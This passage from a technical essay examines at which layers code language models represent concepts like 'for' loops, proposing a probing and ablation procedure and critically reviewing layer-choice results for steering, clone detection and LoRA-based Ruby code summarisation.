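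These are the same layer numbers that Wilam found for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has the same architecture as Qwen2.5. The agreement could be a coincidence, because one study steered behaviour in English and the other counted units that respond to code. But it is consistent with the idea that the change of regime occurs at the same depth in related models.

Further training can move the best layer for steering, even within a model family. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered 14 models towards rhetorical features such as analogy and tried every layer of each. The best layer of Qwen-2.5-32B was 45 in the base version but 25 in the version trained to follow instructions, a shift of almost a third of the model's depth. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it was layer 18 in both versions. The study chose each layer with only 100 prompts, so some of the differences may be noise. Still, a depth measured in a base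 model, like those Yin and colleagues used, may not apply to the version programmers talk to.

The best layer also depends on the purpose. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared probing and steering in three multimodal models. Probes did best at relative depths of 0.29, 0.81 and 1.00, whereas steering worked best between 0.48 and 0.74 in all three. Someone who wants to change a model's output should therefore choose the layer by testing interventions rather than by probe accuracy.

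### A procedure for a new model

The earlier experiments suggest a way to look for the change in a new model:

1. Choose a concept that can occur without its usual keyword, and decide in advance what counts as an example.
2. Write prompts with the construct and prompts with only its keyword. Add a second form of the construct that uses a different keyword, with its own control.
3. Give all the prompts the same number of tokens and the same final token.
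4. Record the units at every layer, and rescale each unit by its usual activity and spread.
5. Repeat the analysis with shuffled labels. For ablations, also switch off random units from the same layer.
6. Plot the result for every layer, with a margin of error from repeated samples of prompts.

A parser can confirm which prompts contain the construct. Wilam also checked that the keyword appeared as a token in the tokenizer's output. This check matters because `format` contains the letters `for` but usually not the `for` token.

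Step 2 needs the second form because checker prompts alone cannot rule out a detector of `for` at the start of a line. Shuffling the labels gives each layer a cut-off suited to its own activations, which helps with the problem of a fixed threshold.

### The procedure applied to `for` loops

For loops, four short headers cover the combinations of keyword and concept:

| | Loop | No loop |
|---|---|---|
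| Contains `for` | `for key, x in items:` | `if "for" in items:` |
| Does not contain `for` | `while key and x in items:` | `if key and x in items:` |

With a typical tokenizer, each header has seven tokens, and all four end in `in items:`. The researcher would make several hundred versions with other variable names, keeping only names that are a single token. They would add `pass` as a body so that a parser can check each header, then cut the prompt off at the colon to restore the common ending. The same line of code should come before every header, so that the keyword is not the first token the model reads.

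For each unit, the researcher takes its highest activity on any token of the header and averages it over the versions. Two scores then separate the keyword from the loop:

loop score = the smaller of (`for` loop − `"for"` in a string) and (`while` loop − plain `if`)

keyword score = the smaller of (`for` loop − `while` loop) and (`"for"` in a string − plain `if`)

Taking the smaller difference means that a unit has to pass both comparisons. Here is what four idealised units would score, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive:

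| The unit responds to | `for` loop | `"for"` in a string | `while` loop | Plain `if` | Loop score | Keyword score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the token `for` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `for` at the start of a line | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the token `while` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| both kinds of loop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last unit counts as a loop unit. It could still be detecting only the words `for` and `while` at the start of a line, like the doubtful loop key in PolyCoder. A harder test is to compare `sum(items)`, which goes through the whole collection, with `len(items)`, which only looks up its length. Few units may pass this test. It would need several such pairs, because adding numbers differs from counting them in other ways too.

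To set the cut-offs, the researcher shuffles the labels of the prompts, recalculates the scores, and finds the value that only 1% of the units in each layer exceed. Any share well above 1% with the real labels is then evidence of a response. With invented numbers, a 28-layer model might give this result:

| Layer | Relative depth | Keyword units | Loop units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 9% | 1% |
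| 7 | 0.25 | 6% | 3% |
| 14 | 0.50 | 4% | 5% |
| 21 | 0.75 | 3% | 7% |
| 28 | 1.00 | 3% | 4% |

Loop units begin to outnumber keyword units somewhere between layers 7 and 14, but are most common around layer 21. A study could therefore correctly report a relative depth of 0.25 to 0.5 if it measured the crossover, or 0.75 if it measured the peak. Publishing the full curves for both kinds of unit would show that these results are consistent. If the curves crossed several times or never, the model would have no single change of regime.

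The researcher can check the result with a probe, which doesn't rely on individual units. The researcher trains it at the final colon to distinguish `for` loops from `"for"` in a string, then tests it on `while` loops and plain `if` lines. A probe that has learned only about the word `for` should score about 50%. Before layer 1, the vectors at the colon are identical in all four groups, so a score other than 50% there would mean the experiment contains a mistake. This is a harder test than the one Wilam's probes passed at every layer of Qwen.

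Even a good probe may not single out a layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested probes for three concepts at ten depths in a LLaMA, a Qwen and a Gemma model. From three-eighths of the way up, the scores for each concept in each model varied by at most 0.04 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best layer scored at most 0.006 higher than the layer used in the study's main experiments, which was at a relative depth of about 0.44. With differences this small, a new sample of prompts could easily produce a different "best" layer.

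The last step is to switch off the loop units, one layer at a time, and see whether the model gets worse at continuing loops. Python allows `break` and `continue` only inside a loop, so the probability the model assigns them in the loop body is a suitable measure. The researcher should select the units using only `for` loops, test them on `while` loops, and compare the effect with that of switching off many random sets of units, since the effect may be as small as it was in Wilam's ablation of Qwen.

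### What depends on the choice of layer

Yin and colleagues tested whether their concept layers are useful for two practical tasks. The first was clone detection, deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing even if they look different. They classified a pair as clones if the cosine similarity between the two programs' averaged vectors exceeded a cut-off. They chose the cut-off on separate validation data but did not train the model for the task.

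| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | F1 at that layer | F1 from asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 0.28 | 0.823 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 38 | 0.59 | about 0.86 | 0.768 |

The comparison with asking the model directly is less impressive than it looks, because Yin and colleagues used base models, which aren't specially trained to answer questions. If half the test pairs are clones, always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.67, almost as high as Llama's score from prompting.

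The comparison between layers is more informative because the researchers tested every layer of both models. The best layers fell inside the concept bands, which they had identified using a different collection of programs. Depth therefore mattered for this method. But the bands and the clone detector both rely on cosines between averaged vectors, so their agreement does not show that the same layers would be best for another method.

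The result also shows that the best relative depth for one model can be wrong for another. Llama's best relative depth, 0.28, corresponds to layer 18 in Qwen, well below Qwen's concept band.

The second task was writing short English summaries of code. Yin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable matrices called adapters. They trained the adapters on Python and Java, which have plenty of data, and then on a limited amount of Ruby. The scores below measure how much the model's Ruby summaries overlap with human-written ones. BLEU-4 counts shared sequences of up to four words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both summaries in the same order.

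| Training | Position of the adapters | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.80 | 21.56 |
| Ruby only | broad range of layers | 14.80 | 30.37 |
| Ruby only | concept layers | 13.09 | 28.00 |
| Python and Java, then Ruby | broad range of layers | 14.66 | 30.18 |
| Python and Java, then Ruby | concept layers and above | 16.15 | 31.80 |

Restricting the adapters to the concept layers improved BLEU-4 by 1.49 points with both stages of training, but lowered it by 1.71 points with Ruby alone. In the two-stage comparison, the restricted placement scored higher on BLEU-4 for Python, Ruby, Java and JavaScript, but lower for Go and PHP. All the experiments used a single random seed, so it is hard to know how much of a one-point difference is due to chance.

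Yin and colleagues say that the winning method put adapters in the concept layers and all higher ones, which in Llama means layers 8 to 32, so it did not isolate the middle layers either. If the "broad" version covered the whole model, the two differed only in whether training changed the first seven layers. The gain could then come from leaving the early layers unchanged rather than from anything special about layers 8 to 15.

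Unlike the clone-detection experiment, this one has no comparison across depths. Yin and colleagues do not report a version with adapters only in early layers or only in late ones. To show that depth caused the improvement, they would need to adapt a block of eight layers at different depths, keep the training the same, and repeat each run with several seeds.
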